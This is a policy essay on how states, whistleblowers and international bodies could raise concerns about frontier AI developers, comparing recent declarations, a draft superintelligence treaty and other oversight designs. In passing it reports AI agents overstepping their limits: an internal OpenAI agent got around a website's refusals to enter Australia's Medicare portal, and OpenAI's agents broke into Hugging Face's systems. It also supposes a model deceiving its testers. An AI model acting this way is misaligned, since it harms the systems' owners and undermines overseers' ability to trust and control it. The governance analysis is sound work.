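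Evaluation results raise a different problem, because the public may need to know about a danger without learning how to exploit it. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the body could publish that conclusion but withhold the test's questions and answers.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes tiered disclosure, in which different recipients get different amounts of detail. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information about incidents, near misses, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but only governments would learn about a model's architecture, data and training methods. Developers would receive reports only if they contributed their own, and the versions sent to competitors and experts could omit the reporting company's name.

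The proposal recognises that the tiers overlap. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is a safeguard, but it may also make the model more useful, which would make the technique worth stealing. Readers may also be able to identify a company from its tests even if its name is removed. Kolt and two of his co-writers worked at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from keeping training details away from competitors, but an outside expert can usually understand an incident without those details.

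The plan was designed for reports that developers make themselves, mainly to governments they already deal with. An international body would have to change the plan's top tier, because the body's members would include governments that want to copy the technology. Only the body's inspectors should see the most sensitive evidence, while member governments receive the findings and an explanation of how the inspectors reached them. Governments would have to trust conclusions they could not fully check, which they might do more readily if the inspectors came from several rival countries and could publish their disagreements.

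## What rights of referral have been proposed for frontier AI?

Between September and November 2026, governments and the UN made four calls for international action on frontier AI. None would let an outsider file a concern that an international body had to answer. Researchers have written more detailed designs. The fullest, a draft treaty against superintelligence, includes challenge inspections, but the United States and China would both have to approve each inspection.

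### The Call for Control

Norway and Finland launched the first of the four calls, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It came out two days before Anthony Albanese, one of the leaders who signed it, disclosed the Medicare portal intrusion. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

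The power to convene states comes closest to a right of referral. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model is dangerous enough to need special attention, such as being able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. If the institution had to call a meeting whenever a model crossed one, a worried state would not need nine Security Council votes first. But the leaders did not settle who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. If any state could ask for a decision, it would have something like a right of referral, but if the institution relied on developers' own tests, a developer would still control when other states learned of the danger.

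Reports count the signatories differently. The original list has 22 names but covers 20 states, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. By late November, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, counted 32 states and the Commission, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

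For now, the call does not give anyone the right to file a concern or require anyone to answer one. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it is not binding, sets no thresholds and creates no agency. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France brought together about 50 people from governments, AI companies, and research and campaign groups. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its first signatories were the leaders of six countries, ten companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, and four civil society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The US Treasury secretary attended, but neither the United States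 nor China signed.

The signatories promised "early warning systems" to flag "serious cyber and AI control incidents", in the words that Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* quotes. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes several further commitments that bear on referral:

- The signatories will study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
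- Governments plan secure, confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report systemic risks without fear of reprisal.
- Developers will tell the public about their models' known risks and let qualified independent experts evaluate them.
- Policymakers will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

The whistleblower channels are the only part of the four calls that would let an individual formally report a concern. But governments would run them, not an international body, and none of the reported commitments obliges anyone to investigate or answer a report. The early warnings would be useful to other countries, but they are incident reports, which the developer has to start.

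The declaration is voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron argued in a video message that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles to get access to markets, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then. Gill's figures were 17 states and ten developers.

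### Bridgetown and the Manchester Compact

Macron sent that message to an AI safety summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. Opening the summit, Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. In the call he issued at the end, he asked them only to "begin discussions".

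Guterres wants the framework to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that lack expertise. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists no complaints procedure among the framework's elements. Gill said the framework would be a structure for countries to build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. The independent overseers might eventually accept concerns from outsiders, but nobody has proposed requiring them to. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework.

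The help for poorer countries matters to referral because a government that cannot detect an intrusion has nothing to refer. Gill cited figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Even Australia, which is much better equipped, missed the intrusion at the Medicare portal.

A case much like Australia's also came up at the Bridgetown summit. According to Noroeste, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed when asked that a frontier AI lab should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country. She also agreed that her government should have an off switch to block access to the lab's models in an emergency. Barbados could pass such rules without asking an international body, but it has fewer than 300,000 people, and a developer might prefer to leave so small a market. Macron's idea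 of making market access conditional would put more pressure on developers if many countries adopted it together.

Britain is taking its plan to a much smaller group than the UN, the G20, a forum of large economies that includes the United States and China. It takes over the group's presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles:

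1. People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and "quick to report incidents".
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

Burnham has not proposed a way for states or others to raise concerns, or a duty to respond to them. The G20 would also be poorly suited to handling complaints, because it has no permanent staff to receive them and works by consensus. President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will publish details of possible international standards before the G20 next meets, in Miami, so the plan may become more specific.

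### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that has warned for years that AI could wipe out humanity. Their draft treaty would ban building superintelligence, which they describe as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do it safely. They think this might take decades. This makes the treaty much stricter than anything in the four calls.

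The draft restricts training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer's state must report the plan, and inspectors must approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine |

The ban starts at a tenth of the training compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses a systemic risk. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that governments would need to revise. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

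Fixed limits make it much easier to complain about a future danger. Under the draft, unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A state that suspected such training would have to show how large it was, but not that the resulting model would be dangerous.

Inspectors could also check an accusation against each member state's list of its large clusters of AI chips. Each state would have to put these clusters in declared facilities within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. A cluster would count as large if its capacity exceeded that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A developer therefore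 could not easily break the ban with unmonitored chips.

Some accusations would be easier to check than others. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a secret data centre with 10,000 H100 chips from signs such as its power use, but that finding one with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult.

### How a concern would reach the treaty's inspectors

The draft would create a technical body to run the inspections and an Executive Council to oversee it. Member states could share findings from their own intelligence services and take part in challenge inspections modelled on those for chemical weapons. If a state discovered that a training run on its territory exceeded the limits, it would have to stop the run and report it.

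The draft also provides for protected reporting channels at the technical body and whistleblower protections and incentives. This would remove one obstacle for an employee like the engineer in San Francisco, because an international body would be designated to receive her report. The United States would still have to change its own laws to stop her employer from dismissing or suing her.

Insiders would be especially important for enforcing the treaty's most controversial rule, a ban on some AI research. Scher and colleagues argue that limits on training would not be enough, because better methods cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, developers could achieve with about 1.2 × 10²² operations what had once taken 10²⁴. A training run that the treaty had banned as too dangerous would then need little more computing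 than one that required no approval. Satellites cannot detect research on training methods, so inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, which makes it practical to talk to many of them.

Researchers might reasonably see this as surveillance. A body that encouraged them to report each other's ideas would also receive complaints motivated by professional rivalry and would need experts to decide whether an idea fell under the ban.

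### Who could block an inspection

The Executive Council, whose only members at first would be the United States and China, would have to approve every challenge inspection by consensus. Article III of the draft makes no exception for a member whose own territory is the target, so the United States could block an inspection of OpenAI. The draft takes the term "challenge inspection" from the chemical weapons procedure but omits the rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

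Scher and colleagues defend giving two countries so much power by arguing that no agreement would work without both. They also expect each country to keep gathering intelligence on the other, so one that blocked an inspection could not be sure of hiding its activities. The council could invite other states to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but it would not have to, and those states would have no vote.

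Either country could block a training run as well as an inspection, because a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations could start only if American and Chinese inspectors at the site both approved it in writing. A third state with evidence against an American developer might therefore achieve more by persuading China to withhold approval for the developer's next run than by requesting an inspection. This gives the evidence some force, but it also means that either country could hold up the other's companies on a pretext.

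A country that obstructed monitoring could also lose the use of its chips. If the technical body could not verify that a cluster complied with the rules, the owner would have to switch it off. But members of the Executive Council could veto the technical body's decisions, so the shutdown rule would put more pressure on other countries than on the two that build most frontier models.

### States outside the treaty

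A state that did not join would have no right to take part in inspections. Members would also normally refuse to sell it AI chips or the machines that make them. It could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, where inspectors would monitor the chips, though the proposal suggests that members could ban such rentals too. These restrictions are meant to encourage states to join.

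The treaty's inspectors would have no automatic right to enter a country that had not joined. If a developer there came close to building superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. They might have to act on intelligence that no neutral inspector had checked, which would be dangerous if a rival had supplied it.

Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced AI chips are made, would need a special arrangement. It does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI. It would open Taiwan's facilities to inspectors but would not necessarily let Taiwan raise concerns about anyone else.

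The paper acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty it proposes. It suggests starting with measures to build confidence and share information, then adding restrictions in stages. A procedure for asking questions about incidents could fit into the early stages, because it would not require states to limit training first.

### Agencies, certificates and audits

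Several other designs concentrate on inspecting developers or the governments that supervise them, and have less to offer an outsider with a complaint:

| Design | What officials would check | Whom they would hold responsible | Where an outsider's concern might enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence treaty | Chips, training and research | States | Inspections and insiders' reports |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Advanced AI projects | States, developers or both | Tips to the agency |
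| Certification | Each country's AI regulation | States | Evidence for an audit |
| Conditional AI safety treaty | Models, security and management | Developers, through their governments | A national safety institute |

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, including Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. They suggested it should inspect systems, require audits and restrict how developers deploy their models. The next month Guterres said he was favourable to the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. His advisory body on AI did not recommend creating one in its 2024 report, but thought states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks became more serious. The Call for Control revives the idea in more cautious terms.

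A campaign group could send evidence to an agency closely modelled on the IAEA, but would have no right to an answer. A state would be better placed than under the superintelligence treaty, because the IAEA's Board decides by majority and the accused state has no veto. The new agency would still need a formal complaint procedure, which the IAEA lacks.

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organisation should certify countries instead of inspecting individual companies. It would audit whether a country's AI regulation met international standards. Other members would refuse to import products that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and would not sell it chips or other inputs for AI. This would give governments a commercial reason to regulate their developers to those standards.

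Civil aviation works in a similar way. In 2015 auditors from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and the agency published a warning, which it lifted in 2017 after Thailand improved its supervision. These measures did not require evidence that a particular airline was about to crash. But the process began with an audit rather than a complaint, and outsiders would also be unable to start the process under AI certification unless they could request an early audit and get an answer.

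The third design is a conditional AI safety treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed in 2025 after reviewing earlier plans. Development above a set computing threshold could continue only under close oversight. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of a developer's models, security and governance, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

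The conditional treaty fits warnings about future danger better than the other two designs, because auditors would examine a model while its developer was still working on it. It is also closer to what governments already do. The Paris Call's signatories plan to use the work of an existing network of national institutes, according to ABC Color. But the proposal does not set out a way for outsiders to start an audit. An outsider would probably have to convince a national institute first, and a citizen of a country without one would have to approach another country's.

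### Trying the proposals on the Medicare intrusion

If the four calls had been in effect in June 2026, the Paris Call would have helped Australia most, because OpenAI signed it. A warning on 12 August, when OpenAI already had a record of the intrusion, would have shortened Australia's 84-day wait by 29 days. OpenAI could not have warned Australia during the first 55 days, because it had not yet noticed what its agent had done. OpenAI might also have decided that an intrusion into a statistics portal was not serious enough for a warning.

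The institution in the Call for Control would probably not have met, because states would be likely to set capability thresholds with far greater dangers in mind than an agent that gets around a website's refusals. The Bridgetown framework could have helped Australia improve its defences. If the United States had signed the Manchester Compact, Australia could have quoted the US government's promise. Under any of these texts, Australia's next step would still have been to complain to Altman, as Albanese did.

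The superintelligence treaty would have covered the model's training but done little about the agent's intrusion into Australia's website. An internal OpenAI model of 2026 would almost certainly have been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. If OpenAI had trained the model after the treaty took effect, Australia could have accused the United States of allowing a banned training run. If OpenAI had trained it earlier, the company could have kept using it, because the treaty restricts further training of older models but not their ordinary use.

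The treaty's inspectors might also have missed the intrusion. At a data centre, they would mainly check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. They would not normally track which websites an agent entered. Australia could have asked for a challenge inspection to get OpenAI's logs, but the United States could have refused.

Certification would have suited Australia's complaint about supervision better. Australia could have told the auditors that American law did not require OpenAI to watch its agents closely or to report the intrusion. The auditors would have assessed whether American regulation met the agreed standard, and the intrusion would have been one piece of evidence that it did not. Australia would not have had to prove that the United States had broken a treaty or that OpenAI had meant to enter the portal.

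Certification would have given Australia a better procedure for its general complaint, but it would not have helped with the most urgent questions, such as which files the agent had opened. An audit of American regulators might have taken a year or more, and the United States would hardly have lost its certificate over one minor intrusion. Other countries would also have hesitated to restrict trade in AI with the United States, since many of them depend on American models and chips.

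### Who may file, about whom, and how early?

The proposed designs mostly cover what inspectors should check, and leave open most questions about who can ask for a check. The superintelligence treaty gives states and insiders a way to raise concerns. Victims and campaign groups have no clear place in any of the designs, though the Paris Call shows that governments will sign a text alongside them. Hugging Face and OpenAI both signed it, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. None of the reported commitments lets one signatory file a complaint about another. The cooperation mechanism that the signatories plan to study could include such a right. Companies that have promised to report incidents would find it awkward to refuse questions about them.

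Under a complaint procedure, a body could first put questions about an incident to the developer, which has the logs, and set a deadline for answering. If the developer did not answer, the body could turn to the host state, which can order the company to cooperate. Australia would then have had a reason to involve the US government only if OpenAI had refused to explain the incident.

The proposals differ most on whether a future danger is enough to justify a complaint. A limit on training compute lets a state complain before anyone has trained the model, but it would ban some harmless models and miss dangerous ones that took less compute. A capability threshold is closer to what people worry about, but someone has to test the model to know it has crossed the threshold, and the developer usually does so first. A body that waited for a serious incident would have the strongest evidence, but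 the harm would already have happened.

A warning also has to be specific enough for someone to check. In late November Britain's AI Security Institute told Burnham it believed, though it remained highly uncertain, that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them. Burnham cited the letter when he told a parliamentary committee that he wanted a G20 agreement. The letter would have failed as a referral because it gave inspectors no model to test and no company to question. An employee who reported that a particular model had deceived its testers on a particular day would give them both. Her report would be narrower than the institute's warning about the future of AI, but an international body could ask the developer for the test records and check whether she was right.

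## Would the states that host developers accept a right of referral?

The United States and China show no sign of letting other states start an inquiry into their developers. The US government rejects international control of AI outright. China calls for international cooperation but has not publicly accepted foreign inspection of Chinese companies. But in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which could give each of them a quicker warning than Australia got about the Medicare portal.

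### What the two governments have said

President Donald Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that he said he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the industrial revolution, and that his government would watch AI through the Department of Justice.

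His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, repeated the message at the Security Council the next day. He said that elected Americans would regulate AI for Americans and that other countries should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk. The Indian Express reported that he thought international bodies should share good practice and help countries build their own expertise. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him as saying that even dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". A right of referral that ended in inspections would clearly fall under this objection. A duty to answer another government's questions might pass as dialogue, although Kratsios left little room for it.

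China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that AI needed better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. According to dpa-AFX, he also said technology giants should submit to regulation by law and oversight by the public. But the reports of his speech do not mention oversight by an international body.

China's record on inspections suggests it would want a high threshold for referrals. During the 1996 negotiations on the nuclear test ban, China wanted to require two-thirds of the treaty's council to approve any inspection, while the United States wanted a lower threshold. They settled on 30 votes out of 51, and neither country has ratified the treaty.

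### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington at the end of that September week. They set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that US treasury secretary Scott Bessent later described the channel as a direct line for alerting each other to serious incidents.

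The channel's value will depend on details that neither government had published by mid-November. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the channel. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought a hotline could help if an AI agent entered sensitive infrastructure and the victim suspected a deliberate attack. The victim would then need to be able to ask questions as well as receive alerts. If the final text allows this, the United States will have accepted that its main rival has a limited right to question it.

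After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi had called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control. Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that AI should not take major military action on its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check this.

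These agreements are a marked change from Trump's speech in September, and they came while he believed the United States was well ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that this confidence made it easier for Trump to approve the talks, but that an arms control treaty for AI remained very unlikely. The agreements also leave out every other country. Australia could ask Washington or Beijing to raise a concern through the channel, but either might refuse or want something in return.

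### Arguments for refusing and for accepting

Kratsios's appeal to sovereignty has merit, because American voters cannot remove the members of an international council as they can their own lawmakers. An outside body might also impose costs on American companies that its members do not share. But his advice that other countries should regulate for themselves works best for products sold within their borders. Australia could set rules for the version of ChatGPT that Australians use, but it had no practical way to supervise an internal model that OpenAI was running in the United States, even though that model entered an Australian server.

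Kratsios also argued that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. This is a good reason to keep an inexperienced body from ordering changes to a model, but a weaker reason to refuse questions, since foreign governments could learn about AI risks from the answers.

Trump's objection is more about losing a lead. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that he said the United States was at least a year ahead of China and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up". He also said that China wanted to stop American progress. Both fears are reasonable, since an inspector could learn valuable methods and a rival could use a complaint to cause delay. Managed access and careful screening reduce these dangers but don't remove them. A leading country may still decide that the harm from even a small leak would outweigh the benefits of inspections.

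How much a right of referral would hinder innovation depends on what a referral can set off. A company that has already investigated an incident can answer questions about it with fairly little effort. An order to stop training could do more harm, because a developer could lose its place in the market after a few weeks' delay. A host state could accept referrals that lead to questions without accepting ones that lead to such orders.

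Other states can reply that they bear risks they had no part in choosing. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that AI posed a threat "that none can contain alone", according to The Indian Express. Secretary-General António Guterres asked the countries that lead in AI to share information about new safety risks, Xinhua reported. People outside the host states also benefit from frontier AI. But a customer can weigh a model's benefits against its risks before buying it, while Services Australia had no such choice about OpenAI's internal agent.

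This argument supports a right to information more strongly than a right to stop development. A state needs to know what has entered its systems, whatever its view of AI. The United States and China accepted much the same reasoning when they agreed to alert each other.

### How much scrutiny would developers accept?

Some American developers have gone further than their government. Sam Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe, according to Xinhua. He also said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. Dario Amodei went further still by calling for verification by states. No Chinese developer spoke at the meeting.

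What these companies have actually signed at home leaves them more control. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia joined Trump in signing a two-page White House accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

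1. internal controls that monitor models, including for unintended hacking;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports.

The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed in December to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

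These audits could make an agent less likely to enter a foreign website. But the company hires the auditor, and the findings go to its own board. The published terms give a foreign victim no way to request an audit or read the result. A modest right of referral could build on the accord by letting a foreign government ask the auditor a question and receive a summary of the answer. The company would have to reveal little that the auditor did not already know, and the US government would not have to admit foreign inspectors.

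Developers also have commercial reasons to support outside scrutiny in general terms. It reassures customers, and a common standard may be easier to meet than dozens of national ones. Willingness to answer a hostile complaint would be better evidence of their support than a speech, but nobody has yet tested it.

### What American reservations do to inspections

The United States has accepted foreign inspectors before, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and trade was part of the reason. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that do not join, and the American chemical industry warned that staying out could put up to $600 million in annual sales at risk. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it took effect.

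Congress then limited inspections through the implementing law of 1998, which allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security and prohibits inspectors from sending samples to laboratories outside the United States. The convention does not allow reservations to its articles, and under international law a state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach. If a president refused a challenge inspection, the United States would probably be breaking the convention, but the inspectors would still be unable to enter the site.

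The president's power to refuse an inspection is a more serious limit than the ban on exporting samples. The OPCW normally sends samples to at least two independent laboratories, so the ban makes results from an American site easier to dispute, but inspectors can still enter the site, interview staff and analyse samples there. A refusal can leave them with no evidence at all. A government considering a request has to consider that accusing the United States would strain relations and might bring only a public refusal.

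No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so no president has had to use this power. American arms control specialists warned that other countries would copy the exemptions. A country can cite the American rule when it resists an inspection, even if its own law has no similar rule. The United States would then have trouble insisting that a suspected violator give inspectors full access.

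The American version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, contains a broader exception. It excludes inspectors from activities "with direct national security significance", and the United States decides which activities those are. Other countries could tolerate this because they already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons. It accepted inspections largely to show countries without nuclear weapons that the same checks would not put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. China's protocol covers even less and mainly requires China to report on its nuclear dealings with other countries.

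The same exception would do far more damage to an AI agreement, because the host states would be the main ones that others wanted to inspect. A developer may also supply the same model to an army and to the public, whereas governments can keep military and civilian reactors on separate sites. Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On that view, almost any frontier model could count as a matter of national security.

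An AI agreement could preserve part of the right by allowing the exception only for site visits. The host state would still have to answer written questions, preserve records and offer another way to resolve the concern. If it refused an inspection, it could also temporarily lose its own right to request them. Requiring model weights to stay in the host state would do little harm, because inspectors should not take them away anyway.

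### Market access

Other countries can act without the host states by setting conditions on sales. President Emmanuel Macron urged this in a video message reported by dpa-AFX, with the Paris Call's principles as the condition. Those principles do not include a right of referral, but governments could add one. Developers selling in the participating countries would then have to answer questions from a named body by a deadline and admit evaluators when the body had good reason to send them.

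Governments that control access to a large market have the most leverage over developers, above all the European Union. The EU already has most of the powers it would need, since the European Commission can demand records from developers and restrict their models. Without needing the United States to agree, the EU could amend the AI Act so that a foreign government or a campaign group could file a complaint about a model and receive a decision with reasons. A company could comply without exposing its weights, and if it refused, Europeans would know that its models lacked this protection.

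The most likely American response is economic pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. China could use its Data Security Law, which forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A company might then have to choose between breaking the buyer's conditions and breaking Chinese law.

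Developers could also hold back their products, as Apple did in 2024 when it delayed several AI features in the EU, citing European competition rules. Losing access to a model can harm security as well as the economy. According to The Indian Express, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. A sales ban also does little about models whose weights anyone can download, or about internal models that developers do not sell.

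### Control of chip supplies

Developers need advanced chips to train and run frontier models, so suppliers could sell only to developers that accept referrals. A supplier could write this condition into its contracts, or a government could attach it to export licences. A developer that refused to cooperate with an inquiry would stop receiving new chips, but the cutoff would take effect slowly because its existing chips would keep working.

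The United States has the strongest position because Nvidia and other American companies design most of the leading chips, and it uses that position to protect its lead. AsiaOne reports that the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which is not the company's best. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, where they had been renting computing power, so a government can put conditions on the use of chips as well as their sale. But the United States could hardly require Chinese developers to accept a procedure that it rejected for American ones.

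Without the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands have most of the leverage. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML builds the only machines that can print their finest patterns. South Korea supplies much of the memory. All three countries depend on the United States for part of their security. ASML also makes a key component of its machines in California, and American export rules can apply to foreign products that use American technology. The United States could therefore punish a supplier that used its position against American developers, and the supplier would also lose some of its best customers.

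China can retaliate too. In response to American tariffs in 2025, it restricted exports of rare earths, minerals needed for many electronic products, CBS News notes. China is also trying to replace foreign chips. Bessent said that it had ordered few H200s while it built its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind. KJZZ quotes Trump as warning that if the United States refuses to sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". Each new restriction gives China more reason to make its own chips.

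Trump has also said he will not let American companies build data centres abroad. If he stops them, fewer countries will host the computers that run American models, so fewer will have the chance to inspect them under their own law.

### A club of willing states

A group of countries could accept referrals among themselves. Each member would let the others, and perhaps their citizens, raise concerns about any developer working on its territory, and would pass the laws needed to make the developer answer them. Members could share a small staff of inspectors and publish the inspectors' findings.

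If Britain and France joined such a club, its members could raise concerns about some frontier developers, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and Mistral has its in Paris. According to Global Times, Macron told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit models themselves, but also that France intended to compete in building them. Accepting complaints about Mistral would show that France was willing to follow the rules it wanted for others.

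The club could also examine the effects of foreign models inside its members' borders. If Australia belonged, it could invite the inspectors to study the Medicare portal's servers and question OpenAI. The company would not have to reply unless Australian law or its own promises required it to. Members would gain real leverage only by combining the club with a shared market, for example by giving faster approval to models from developers that cooperated.

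The United States might respond as it has to the International Criminal Court, which can try Americans for crimes committed on a member's territory even though the United States has never joined. During the 2000s, the United States persuaded about 100 governments to promise not to hand over Americans to the court, and it suspended military aid to many that refused. In 2025 it imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several of its judges. An AI club could face the same country-by-country pressure, and its smaller members would be the easiest to separate from the group.

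China's objection would be political. Fu Cong accused countries of forming a "petty us-versus-them clique in the tech sector", dpa-AFX reported. The club could partly answer him by admitting any country that accepted the same duties, including China, and by publishing its rules for choosing cases. Developers might move sensitive work to countries outside the club, though moving hundreds of researchers would be harder than changing where a model runs.

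A club would be easier to start than a treaty with both host states, and its members could correct mistakes in the procedure before larger countries had to trust it. Members could begin with minor incidents, for which the evidence is accessible and a wrong finding does limited harm. The Medicare intrusion would have been a suitable first case, though a difficult one for OpenAI, which would have had to decide whether to answer a body that its own government did not recognise.
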